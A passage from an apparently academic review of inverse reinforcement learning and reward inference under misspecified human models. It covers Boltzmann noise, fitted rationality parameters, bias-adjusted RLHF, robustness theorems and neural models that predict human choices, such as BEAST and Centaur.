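|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merges between the two cars under all four reward functions, so the observer learns almost nothing about the reward. With a horizon of 3 or 5, drivers who care enough about speed swerve off the road to overtake and the others merge, so the observer can tell which of two groups the reward function belongs to.

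If two reward functions lead to overtaking and two to merging, the observer is always left with two candidates and a log loss of log 2, or 0.693, which is almost exactly the result for a horizon of 3. If one leads to overtaking and three to merging, the observer identifies the reward function a quarter of the time and is left with three candidates otherwise. The average log loss is then ¾ × log 3, or 0.824, which matches the result for a horizon of 5.

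Random noise can be informative for a similar reason. Suppose one action is worth 1, 2 or 3 and the alternative is worth 0. A perfectly rational person always takes the first action, so the observer never learns its value. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who knows β can work out the value from how often the person takes the action.

In the random worlds, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the observer learned more than from a rational person. But Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias before running their statistical comparison, so the result shows only that a bias can help. Many strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it, though a rough model is enough to do better than the Boltzmann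 assumption.

### Fitting the noise instead of the bias

Chan and colleagues gave their Boltzmann observer a fixed β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) examines how well the same model does if the observer estimates β from data.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours, with a reward function that gave each colour a number. The simulated people could give feedback by demonstrating a route, choosing between two routes, or stopping a robot partway along one. The observer first collected feedback on four known reward functions and found the β that made that feedback most likely. It then used this β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. The researchers measured regret, which is 0 when the resulting plan is as good as possible and 1 when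 it is no better than moving at random.

When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, fitting β worked about as well as knowing it. Fitting β also worked much better than the usual default of β = 1 when the feedback was very noisy.

The researchers then gave the demonstrators one of three biases that the observer didn't know about. Fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias, but not for optimism. The fitted model often still did much worse than an observer who knew the true bias. The longer 2022 version of the paper combined myopia with extremal bias. The default had a regret of 0.37, the fitted model 0.11, and the observer who knew both biases 0.05. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two results are too close to tell apart.

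The default of β = 1 matched the noise level in these biased demonstrations. But the bias made the choices less reliable than noise alone would have, so the best β was lower. For myopic demonstrators, lowering the assumed β to 0.5 closed much of the gap with the fitted model, while raising it to 5 widened the gap.

Fitting β fails for optimism partly because the best β differs from one reward function to another, so a value calibrated on known tasks transfers poorly to new ones. When the optimism is extreme, no reward function makes the Boltzmann model match the behaviour well. Under extreme myopia, the Boltzmann model fits the behaviour closely and the best β is stable, but nearly every reward function fits equally well. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the observer can recover the reward.

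### Why it is worse to overestimate β

Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a β did far more harm than assuming too low a one. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, and the observer has no idea which. The person's true β is 1, so they take the better option 73% of the time. The observer sees a single choice:

| β assumed | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the choice) | 0.69 |
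| 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1.35 |

An observer who assumes a β five times too low learns less than they could have. Assuming a β five times too high is much worse than ignoring the choice, because a single mistake leaves the true reward function with a probability of only 0.7%. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also prove that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains among the best explanations whatever β the observer assumes. They therefore recommend erring on the low side.

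If the slips are random, more data eventually corrects an overestimate in this example, because the person picks the better option more often than the worse one. More data doesn't correct the mistake about the short-sighted person who always takes the snack.

In some settings, a wrong β does no harm. An observer who assumes twice the true β can fit the same behaviour with rewards half as large, which leaves the best plan unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument for a person who differs from the observer's model only in noise level. The argument holds only if the observer considers the rescaled rewards possible. Ghosal and colleagues' candidate reward functions all had the same overall size, so their observer couldn't compensate this way.

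### Real people with a difficult controller

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people. They told the participants how much each colour was worth, and these values were the rewards that the method was supposed to recover. They deliberately made demonstrations hard to give. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the participant didn't react in time. Participants had no time limit when comparing two finished routes.

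Fitting β gave better results than assuming β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02), but made no significant difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes (p = 0.34). The benefit was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). If the fitted β shows that someone's demonstrations are unreliable, the system can request comparisons instead. Comparisons also avoid some biases, since a person judging two finished routes doesn't have to predict where any move will lead.

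The study is one of the few that measure reward inference from real people, but it is small. The results come from 35 trials by the seven participants, and the p-values are too low if the test treated trials by the same person as independent. Many of the mistakes probably came from slow reactions to a fast game, which is close to the kind of error the Boltzmann model describes. The study provides little evidence about temptation or false beliefs.

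### How the two findings fit together

Chan and colleagues found that using the Boltzmann model for biased people can be worse than not using it, while Ghosal and colleagues found that it works for many biases. The main difference is that the first study fixed β at 10 and the second fitted it.

In the café example, the observer could first watch the short-sighted person in tasks where the meal's value is known and is equally often 0 and 4. The person takes the snack every time, and the best-fitting β is 0. With this β, the observer ignores the person's choices in new tasks and keeps the prior, which gives a log loss of 0.69 instead of 1.43. This is as good as knowing about the bias, because the person takes the snack whatever the meal is worth.

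The drivers are different because their bias makes their behaviour more informative. An observer who knows that a driver plans three steps ahead can infer from the overtaking that this driver cares a lot about speed. An observer who instead assumes a low β would discount the overtaking as probable noise, although it is the most revealing thing the driver does. An observer who fits β learns how much to trust someone's choices, but not in which direction the person tends to err.

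The studies also used different measures. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, which counts only the mistaken beliefs about the reward that lead to a worse plan. Their test is therefore easier to pass than one based on log loss, which penalises every mistaken belief. Their result agrees with that of Shah and colleagues, whose learned planners gained most of their advantage by learning how noisy each demonstrator was.

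Fitting β is therefore a sensible minimum for a researcher who has calibration tasks with known rewards but doesn't know which biases to expect. If there is good evidence of a particular bias, modelling it, even roughly, should work better. Ghosal and colleagues themselves caution against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann noise.

### Lowering β only for suspect answers

Instead of fitting one β for each person, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives every comparison between two answers its own value:

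β = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ sets where β starts to fall, and m sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, m was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a choice with D = 0.3 has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05.

The researchers used a dataset of questions that cover 29 biases, each with an unbiased answer and a biased one. They created artificial ratings that preferred the biased answer a set share of the time, trained a reward function on them, and used it to train a language model. Before this training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows how often it did so afterwards:

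| Ratings for the unbiased and biased answers | Fixed β = 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

No single β could have worked when most of the ratings were biased. If every rating has the same β, three ratings for the biased answer always outweigh one for the other answer, and changing β only rescales the inferred reward. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 gave results as poor as β = 1. If each rating has its own β, three suspect ratings at 0.05 add up to 0.15, and the single good one at 0.95 outweighs them.

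The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. Compared with a fixed β, the language model's score rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four where the judge was close to guessing. The method also depends on the judge looking at the answer the rater chose. In a smaller dataset with 21 test questions, adjusting β according to the chosen answer led to 54.6% unbiased answers. Adjusting it only according to whether the question tended to provoke bias led to 9.4%, no better than a fixed β.

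These are large effects, but no human raters took part. The researchers also used questions with known answers to choose m and θ, and to correct the judge on biases where it was systematically wrong. A probability puzzle has a right answer to check the judge against, but the question of whether a person who keeps smoking is making a mistake does not. The paper acknowledges the risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer.

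## How far a small error in the human model can move the inferred reward

Simulations can show how much harm a particular wrong model does in a particular world, but not whether a nearly correct human model always leads to a nearly correct reward function. If it does, researchers can expect better inferences as they gradually improve their models, but if it doesn't, even a very good model of human bias could produce a badly wrong reward function. Two groups have proved theorems about this question, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

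### When a wrong model does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an observer with unlimited data who assumes one human model, f, while the person really uses another, g. The observer looks for a reward function R̂ that f would turn into the observed behaviour:

f(R̂) = g(R)

Here R is the true reward function. The model f is robust to g if every R̂ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate also require that f give an equivalent reward function when it is the right model, and that the person never behave in a way that is impossible under f.

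An inferred reward R̂ can be equivalent to the true reward R in two senses. The weaker standard requires them to have the same best plans. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the world is too complex for a computer to find the best plan. Suppose a café meal is worth 10, a donut 6 and going hungry 0, and an observer infers 10, 4 and 0. The café is the best plan under both sets of rewards, so the weaker standard is met. The stronger one is not, because tossing a coin between the café and going hungry is worth 5 on average, which is worse than a donut under the true rewards but better than a donut under the inferred ones.

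By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error. Skalse and Abate prove that it is robust to anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and, in every situation, takes the best action most often, because an observer using this model always gives the most frequent action the highest score. If someone picks the best of three restaurants 40% of the time and the others 30% each, the observer arrives at the same plan as if that person had picked the best one 98% of the time.

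The condition is also necessary, so the theorem shows where the Boltzmann model fails. The smoker who wants to quit still smokes on most days, and the naive gym member usually goes home, so in both cases the most frequent action is the wrong one.

The theorem also assumes that some candidate reward function reproduces the behaviour exactly. An observer with a short list of candidates, like the 64 in the simulations of Chan and colleagues, may have no exact match, and then the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

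By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, which merely rescales the rewards. Even then, β has to be the same in every situation, so the result doesn't cover someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home.

*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares the Boltzmann model with the two other standard models. The model that assumes people are perfectly optimal is highly sensitive to error. Maximal causal entropy, a variant of the Boltzmann model that adds a bonus for keeping one's choices random, is somewhere between the optimal and Boltzmann models in sensitivity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests that this variant roughly describes someone who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route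 with connections they might miss.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose a person can accept or refuse an offer that brings a reward of x today and y tomorrow. Refusing is worth 0. The person's discount factor is 0.95 and the true rewards are x = −9 and y = 10, so accepting is worth −9 + 0.95 × 10 = 0.5. With β = 1, they accept about 62% of the time.

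An observer who knows β can work out from this frequency that accepting is worth 0.5 to the person, but not how much of the reward comes today. If the observer assumes the right discount factor, this does no harm, because every pair with x + 0.95y = 0.5 recommends accepting. If the observer assumes 0.90, the candidates are the pairs with x + 0.90y = 0.5:

| Inferred reward today | Inferred reward tomorrow | Value of accepting at 0.90 | Value of accepting at 0.95 |
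|---|---|---|---|
| −8.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18.5 | −20 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

All three pairs fit the behaviour perfectly. An assistant that used the last one with the person's real discount factor would refuse the offer.

The inferred reward can also be wrong when the observer is wrong about what the person expects an action to lead to. Suppose a shortcut is worth 4 if it is clear and −2 if it is blocked. The person knows it is clear half the time, so taking it is worth 1 on average. An observer who thinks the person expects it to be clear 60% of the time could infer rewards of 10 and −12.5, which also average 1 at those odds. At the true odds they average −1.25, so an assistant using those rewards would avoid the shortcut.

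Skalse and Abate prove the result about discounting for any human model in which potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged, which covers nearly every model with exponential discounting. The only exception is a world where the person's actions don't affect what happens next. They found this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They still expected that an assumed factor close to the true one would probably produce a reward function that leads to similar plans.

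### Measuring the distance between reward functions

To test that expectation, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a way to say how wrong an inferred reward function is. They use a distance called STARC, which compares two reward functions in three steps:

1. Some changes to a reward function never affect how it ranks policies. Potential shaping is one, and another is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Of all the versions that differ only in these ways, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
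2. Divide every reward by the square root of that sum, so that the overall scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the straight-line distance between the two results and halve it.

The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. In a one-off choice between a few options, the first step just subtracts the average. Suppose the café is worth 10, a donut 6 and going hungry 2:

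| Inferred rewards | Ordinary distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 5.9 | 0 |
| 6, 10, 2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 2, 6, 10 | 11.3 | 1 |

The first inference is harmless because it only halves every reward, while the second sends the person to the wrong place. Yet the ordinary distance is slightly larger for the first.

A distance of 0.5 is therefore a serious error. It is the distance between a reward function under which all policies are equally good and any reward function under which they are not. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions at this distance as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated, but by their formula orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart.

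They then prove that if the assumed discount factor or dynamics are wrong at all, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. This holds however small the error is, because a counterexample can use rewards of any size. If the observer in the offer example assumes a discount factor of 0.949 instead of 0.95, rewards of 569.9 today and −600 tomorrow still fit the behaviour and still lead the assistant to refuse. A researcher who could rule out rewards that large would avoid this mistake.

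Another of their theorems covers small errors of any kind in the predicted behaviour. For any human model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward function, two nearly identical policies can come from almost opposite reward functions. Suppose one person slightly prefers tea to coffee and chooses tea 50.1% of the time, while another slightly prefers coffee and chooses tea 49.9% of the time. With a human model that is wrong by 0.2 percentage points, we could mistake one person's reward function for the other's, and the STARC distance between the two is 1. In this example the mistake hardly matters to the person, who barely cares which drink they get, but the STARC distance doesn't reflect this because it divides out the scale of the reward.

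Skalse and Abate conclude that guaranteeing accurate inferences about real people may be prohibitively difficult. Published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, so a researcher is very unlikely to get the rate exactly right.

### An error bound that shrinks with the model error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although their first theorem is also discouraging. They describe the reward function by one or more numbers, θ, and suppose that the observer picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable. They measure the error in the human model by its divergence, the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the person takes. A perfect model has a divergence of 0. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time and the model predicts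 50%, the divergence is 0.11.

The first theorem applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. It holds for any recorded data, any assumed model and any limit on the divergence, however small. Hong and colleagues prove that a person could stay within that limit in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred θ could be more than half of the largest possible.

In their example, actions range from 0 to 1, and low actions are better if θ is near 0, while high actions are better if it is near 1. The observer sees the person take action 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But the person's θ might be near 0, and they might have an odd habit of picking actions in a tiny interval around 1 about a billion times more often than the model predicts. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the habit accounts for less than 0.1% of the person's choices, so the model still describes them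 almost perfectly.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the habit has to coincide with exactly the actions the observer happened to record. They require each recorded action to be the person's most likely one, but with continuous actions even the most likely action can be very rare. The person in this example would produce it less than once in a thousand choices.

Their second theorem describes what happens on average over datasets that the person would really produce:

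average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence on the right is an average over the states the person visits and includes only the model's errors at the true reward. c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value.

With unlimited data, the true θ fits the data worse under the assumed model than a perfect description would, by exactly the divergence. The inferred θ fits at least as well as the true θ but no better than a perfect description, so the fits of the true and inferred θ differ by at most the divergence. If moving a distance x from the inferred θ worsens the fit by at least (c/2)x², the true θ must lie within the bound.

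### The two assumptions

The bound requires that exactly one θ best explains the data under the person's real policy. Hong and colleagues call this a rather strong assumption, and make it because they regard ambiguity as a separate problem. The assumption fails for a short-sighted person who takes a nearby snack whatever the distant meal is worth, because every value of the meal explains that choice equally well. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption fails in most real cases.

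The other assumption is strong log-concavity, which means that for every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability must curve downwards by at least c everywhere as a function of θ. Hong and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Making chocolate more rewarding should never make that person switch to vanilla.

The curvature can be very small even in this simple case. Let θ be how much more the person likes chocolate in the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If θ must lie between −1 and 1, c is about 0.2, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error in θ of at most 0.32. If θ can be anything from −5 to 5, c falls to about 0.007 and the allowed error rises to 1.7. Someone who already chooses chocolate almost every time hardly changes their behaviour as they come to like it more, so it is hard to infer from their choices how much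 they like it.

The assumption can also fail in ordinary situations. In Hong and colleagues' example of a 3 × 3 grid, going up from the centre is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, so the graph dips in the middle. An observer who sees the person go up has evidence for both a low θ and a high one, and a small error in the model could determine which fits better.

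Skalse and Abate call strong log-concavity "rather opaque" and point out that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether it usually holds. With unlimited data, the argument above requires strong log-concavity only of the assumed model, so a researcher could at least check whether that model satisfies it.

### What a bound of 80 establishes

Hong and colleagues also work out how large the divergence can be for particular biases. If a person discounts with factor γ* and the observer assumes γ̃, then

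average divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.90, this gives 2 × 4 × 1 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 80.

A model that treats all four actions as equally likely has a divergence of at most log 4, or about 1.4, from any person. A bound of 80 therefore doesn't rule out a model that is far worse than guessing. If the observer assumes 0.95, the bound drops below 1.4 only if the true factor is within about 0.0004 of that value. The researcher must still multiply the bound by 2/c to bound the error in θ.

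The formula shows that the divergence falls to zero as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, roughly in proportion to the gap between them once they are close. It doesn't give a useful estimate of the damage from an error of realistic size, so that estimate has to come from experiments. The matching formula for wrong beliefs about dynamics has (1 − γ)² in the denominator, so it is just as loose when the person looks far ahead.

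### Tests in grids, a landing game and ten people

In their first experiments, Hong and colleagues used three 8 × 4 grids containing lava, a distant goal worth θ and a nearer stopping point worth 1. The true θ was 3, and the observer considered 64 possible values between 1 and 4. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or discounted the future too heavily, while the observer assumed they were unbiased apart from Boltzmann noise.

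The error in θ grew steadily with the divergence. The same amount of bias caused a larger error in some grids than in others. The divergence rose fastest in the grid where misjudging the risk caused the largest error, so it predicted the error better than the strength of the bias did.

The next tests used Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues also studied. The unknown θ was the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others had stopped training too early. Again, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred θ.

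Ten people then played the game. They usually didn't allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the human demonstrator. They started with an observer who assumed nearly optimal play, then mixed more and more of the imitation into the assumed model. The error in the inferred position fell as the imitation's share grew.

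This is limited evidence because the assumed model moved towards an imitation of the same ten people. At the end of the range it was identical to the demonstrator, so the divergence had to fall to zero. The only open question was how the reward error would change along the way, and it fell steadily. The experiment didn't test improvements that predict some choices better and others worse, as adding hyperbolic discounting may do. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept the assumed model optimal and made the demonstrator gradually more human.

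In all of these tests, the unknown reward was a single number. This makes the assumption of a unique best θ much easier to satisfy and rules out the errors that Skalse and Abate describe.

### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

The offer example shows how both groups can be right. Suppose the observer knows that tomorrow's reward is 10 and infers only today's. Assuming a discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.95 gives −8.5 instead of −9, an error of 0.5. Assuming 0.949 gives an error of 0.01. The error in the reward shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, as Hong and colleagues would predict. If both rewards are unknown, they can change together without affecting the behaviour. The fit never gets worse in that direction, so c is 0 and the bound is infinite. Skalse and Abate find their counterexamples in this direction.

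Skalse and Abate also look at the worst case over all reward functions, so one bad pair of them is enough to rule out a guarantee. They acknowledge that a more probabilistic analysis may be more relevant when some reward functions are known to be more likely than others. Suppose a researcher can name a set of reward functions that contains the true one with 95% probability, and the observer picks from that set whenever one of its members fits. If the human model is robust within the set, the inference is accurate with at least 95% probability. In an extreme case, where only one transition in the world carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect the best plan, so assuming the wrong one does no harm.

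The groups also want to use the inferred reward differently. Hong and colleagues want to use it in worlds not yet specified. For any small difference between two reward functions, there is some possible world where it causes a large loss. They therefore can't bound the loss, and measure the distance between the reward parameters instead. Skalse and Abate measure how well the reward function ranks policies in one given world. They show separately that, even when the human model is correct, none of the standard models can guarantee the right plan after the dynamics or the discount factor change, although changing only the starting position is safe.

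The results of Hong and colleagues are the better guide for a researcher who knows the form of the reward and lacks one or two numbers, such as the position of a landing pad. Finding out what a person wants from life is closer to the problem Skalse and Abate analyse, because the reward function could be almost anything.

### Demonstrators who are slightly off target

Another theorem, from *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lies between these two positions. The observer chooses which worlds to watch the demonstrator in, to reduce the ambiguity that a single world leaves. If the demonstrator behaves as the observer assumes, the loss in the worst of the available worlds eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations.

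The theorem extends this to a demonstrator who acts in every world as if they had a slightly different reward function, for example because they slightly misunderstood the task or their choices are a little noisier than the observer assumes. The loss then has an extra term proportional to the demonstrator's own loss, which is the most reward they lose through their behaviour in any of the available worlds. If the observer assumes the wrong noise level, the limit on this term grows with the square of the mismatch.

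More demonstrations don't remove the extra term. They help the observer learn more accurately what the demonstrator seems to want, but this still differs slightly from the demonstrator's actual reward.

This is somewhat reassuring, because a demonstrator whose mistakes lose little reward can't cause a mistake that loses a lot. But the result requires the two reward functions to be extremely close. The permitted difference shrinks with the square of the number of steps. With the settings of the paper's experiments, which have 100 steps and little noise, it is about 0.000005, where the reward function has a length of at most 1. Those experiments used only demonstrators who behaved as assumed.

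Many familiar biases don't fit this description. A reward function that explains daily smoking is far from the actual reward function of a smoker who wants to quit. Someone who walks to a noodle shop without knowing it is closed may seem to like the walk in one neighbourhood and dislike it in another, so no single reward function explains their behaviour everywhere.

### What this means for the three approaches

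The first theorem of Skalse and Abate can help a researcher decide whether to specify a bias by hand. If people usually choose the best action and their errors are scattered, the Boltzmann model can find the right plan without a hand-specified bias. Specifying one is most needed when the usual action is the wrong one, as with the smoker. The strength of the bias then matters more if the reward function is unrestricted. Assuming k = 0.5 instead of 1 did little harm in the donut example, but the observer had only two meals to compare. The theorems on discounting cover exponential discounting, and Skalse and Abate leave open whether an analogous result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

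The theorem about continuous models also applies to a planner learned by a neural network, since the network's policy changes continuously with the rewards it takes as input. Reducing its prediction error can't guarantee an accurate reward function unless something else limits which rewards are possible. Labelled examples can provide that limit. Given enough real offers, a network that maps behaviour straight to reward, like that of Schwarzer and colleagues, would learn that nobody gains 569.9 today and loses 600 tomorrow.

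With a derived model, the harm from assuming the wrong limit on thinking depends on what that limit controls. In Ortega and Braun's derivation it sets β, and a wrong β doesn't change the ranking of policies. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, a person's discount curve comes from how vaguely they foresee the future, so an error about that vagueness resembles a wrong discount factor. Assuming that a driver has noticed the ice when they haven't resembles an error about dynamics. Deriving a person's biases from limits on thinking doesn't make the inference less sensitive to errors in the model, so the researcher still has to measure the limits separately or narrow down the possible rewards.

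## Whether predicting choices well also reveals preferences

In experiments by Shah and colleagues, the planner that best predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions got 72.4% of them right but recovered only 2.6% of the attainable reward. The researchers could detect this failure because they had set the simulated demonstrator's rewards themselves. Studies of real people usually measure only how well a model predicts choices. With enough data, learned models now predict choices better than most theories do, so it matters whether good predictions are also evidence about what people want.

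### Theory as a substitute for data

In many of the largest studies, people choose between gambles. Most people refuse an even chance of winning or losing $100, although on average it pays the same as not playing. Prospect theory, the best-known hand-specified model of such choices, weights losses more heavily than gains and distorts probabilities. A newer theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), starts from each gamble's average payoff and adds four tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome and avoiding immediate regret.

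Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, used BEAST to prepare a neural network for human data:

1. Generate about 100,000 pairs of gambles and calculate how often people would choose each gamble if BEAST were right.
2. Train the network to reproduce these simulated choices.
3. Continue training on real choices, in very small steps so that the network keeps what it has learned.

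They tested the network on data from a 2015 prediction competition, which covered only 150 choice problems. Each model had to predict the percentage of people choosing each gamble. The table gives the typical error, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error:

| Model | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neural network without BEAST | 27 |
| Best other machine-learning method without BEAST | 23 |
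| BEAST alone | 10 |
| Best earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning | 8 |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST | 7 |

Bourgin and colleagues then collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems. With 1% of the training data, the pretrained network had a typical error of 13 points, compared with 20 for a network that started from scratch. With all of the data, both had an error of 9.7 points. Through pretraining, the network had learned from BEAST what it could otherwise learn only from thousands of problems.

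A later competition, described in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019), gave a similar result. The winner among the 20 entries combined BEAST with machine learning, a version of BEAST without machine learning came a close second, and the only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th. The winning model predicted a new person's choices about as well as the average of 24 other people's choices would, while the entry without theory did about as well as the average of 15. In the 2025 version of the paper, Plonsky and colleagues report that the winning model also beats neural networks trained on extensive data, so theory can help even when data are plentiful.

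However, a theory can improve predictions without being right. Plonsky and colleagues point out that an algorithm like theirs would gain just as much from BEAST's predictions if they were inverted, with 70% replaced by 30%, because it would learn to undo the inversion.

### More accurate models with less definite preferences

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 problems to compare theories with different amounts of freedom. Expected utility theory, for instance, values a gamble at

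V = Σ p u(x)

where p is the probability of each payoff x, and u(x) is how much the person values that payoff. Peterson and colleagues let a neural network find the best u. They then relaxed the theory's other assumptions and counted how often each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose:

| Model | What the networks learn | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | The value of each payoff | 81.4% |
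| Prospect theory | The value of each payoff and the weight of each probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two value functions, two probability weightings, and when to use each | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Any pattern involving both gambles | 84.8% |

The learned value function needed about a quarter of the data to outperform the ones researchers had proposed, and the learned version of prospect theory needed about a fifth. On datasets as small as earlier ones, the researchers' theories did better. The unconstrained network needed the most data, and the mixture of theories predicted about as well with less. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) similarly found that a neural network trained on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 strategic games predicted choices better than the leading theories.

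The models that better predict choices between gambles give a less definite account of what people want. The mixture model combines two value functions, one that weights gains and losses equally and one that gives losses more weight, and it shifts between them depending on the gambles on offer. Its estimate of how much people mind losing $50 therefore varies with the pair of gambles. The unconstrained network has no value function to inspect.

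These models also mostly predict group averages. If 60% of people choose a gamble, it could be that everyone slightly prefers it or that people have strong, opposite preferences. Peterson and colleagues did adjust the mixture to individuals, and it predicted their choices somewhat better than prospect theory did (mean squared error of 0.058 versus 0.063).

### Learning to predict guesses

*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) reports that networks trained on choices13k did much worse on data from laboratory experiments. One of these networks had a typical error of 14 points on the 2015 competition's test problems, twice that of a network trained first on BEAST and then on laboratory choices.

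The online and laboratory participants differed most when one gamble was clearly better. Suppose gamble A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and gamble B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. For any amount, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more. In 95% of such problems, laboratory participants chose the better gamble between 84% and 100% of the time. For the online participants, whom Bourgin and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, the range was 62% to 97%.

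Thomas and colleagues could explain more than half of the difference between the datasets by assuming that 28% of the online participants guessed and the rest chose more noisily than people in the laboratory. They modeled the extra noise by multiplying the log odds of each choice by 0.62, which is the same as lowering β by 38%. If 95% of laboratory participants would choose the better gamble, the model predicts that 76% of online participants would.

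Almost everyone prefers more money to less, so these problems are a rare case where researchers can be fairly sure what people want. To predict the online choices well, a model has to learn how often people choose the gamble they don't want. Anyone who interpreted its predictions as preferences would conclude that people care less about money when they are online.

### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a single model built to predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment. They trained Meta's language model Llama on written records from 160 psychology experiments, which together contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They used 90% of the participants in each experiment for training and tested Centaur on the rest against 14 specialised models, including prospect theory and hyperbolic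 discounting.

Centaur predicted better in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average log loss on people's responses was 0.44, against 0.56 for the specialised models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means the models typically assigned probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56%, respectively, to the response the person gave. Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data, including one on logical reasoning.

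The comparison gave Centaur an advantage. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one. For example, a hyperbolic model with the same discount rate k for everyone can't adjust its predictions for a person who is unusually patient.

Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's lead came from patterns in the sequence of choices. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four without the task instructions, and also when the instructions told it always to answer "J". On two tasks, it beat them even when given only the record of which options people had chosen. Centaur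 did better with the original text, so it does use some of the other information. But a record of choices contains no information about what the options offered, so a model can predict well from it without representing what anyone wanted.

Other critics object to Centaur as an explanation of the mind. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks basic human limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that the same method could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them.

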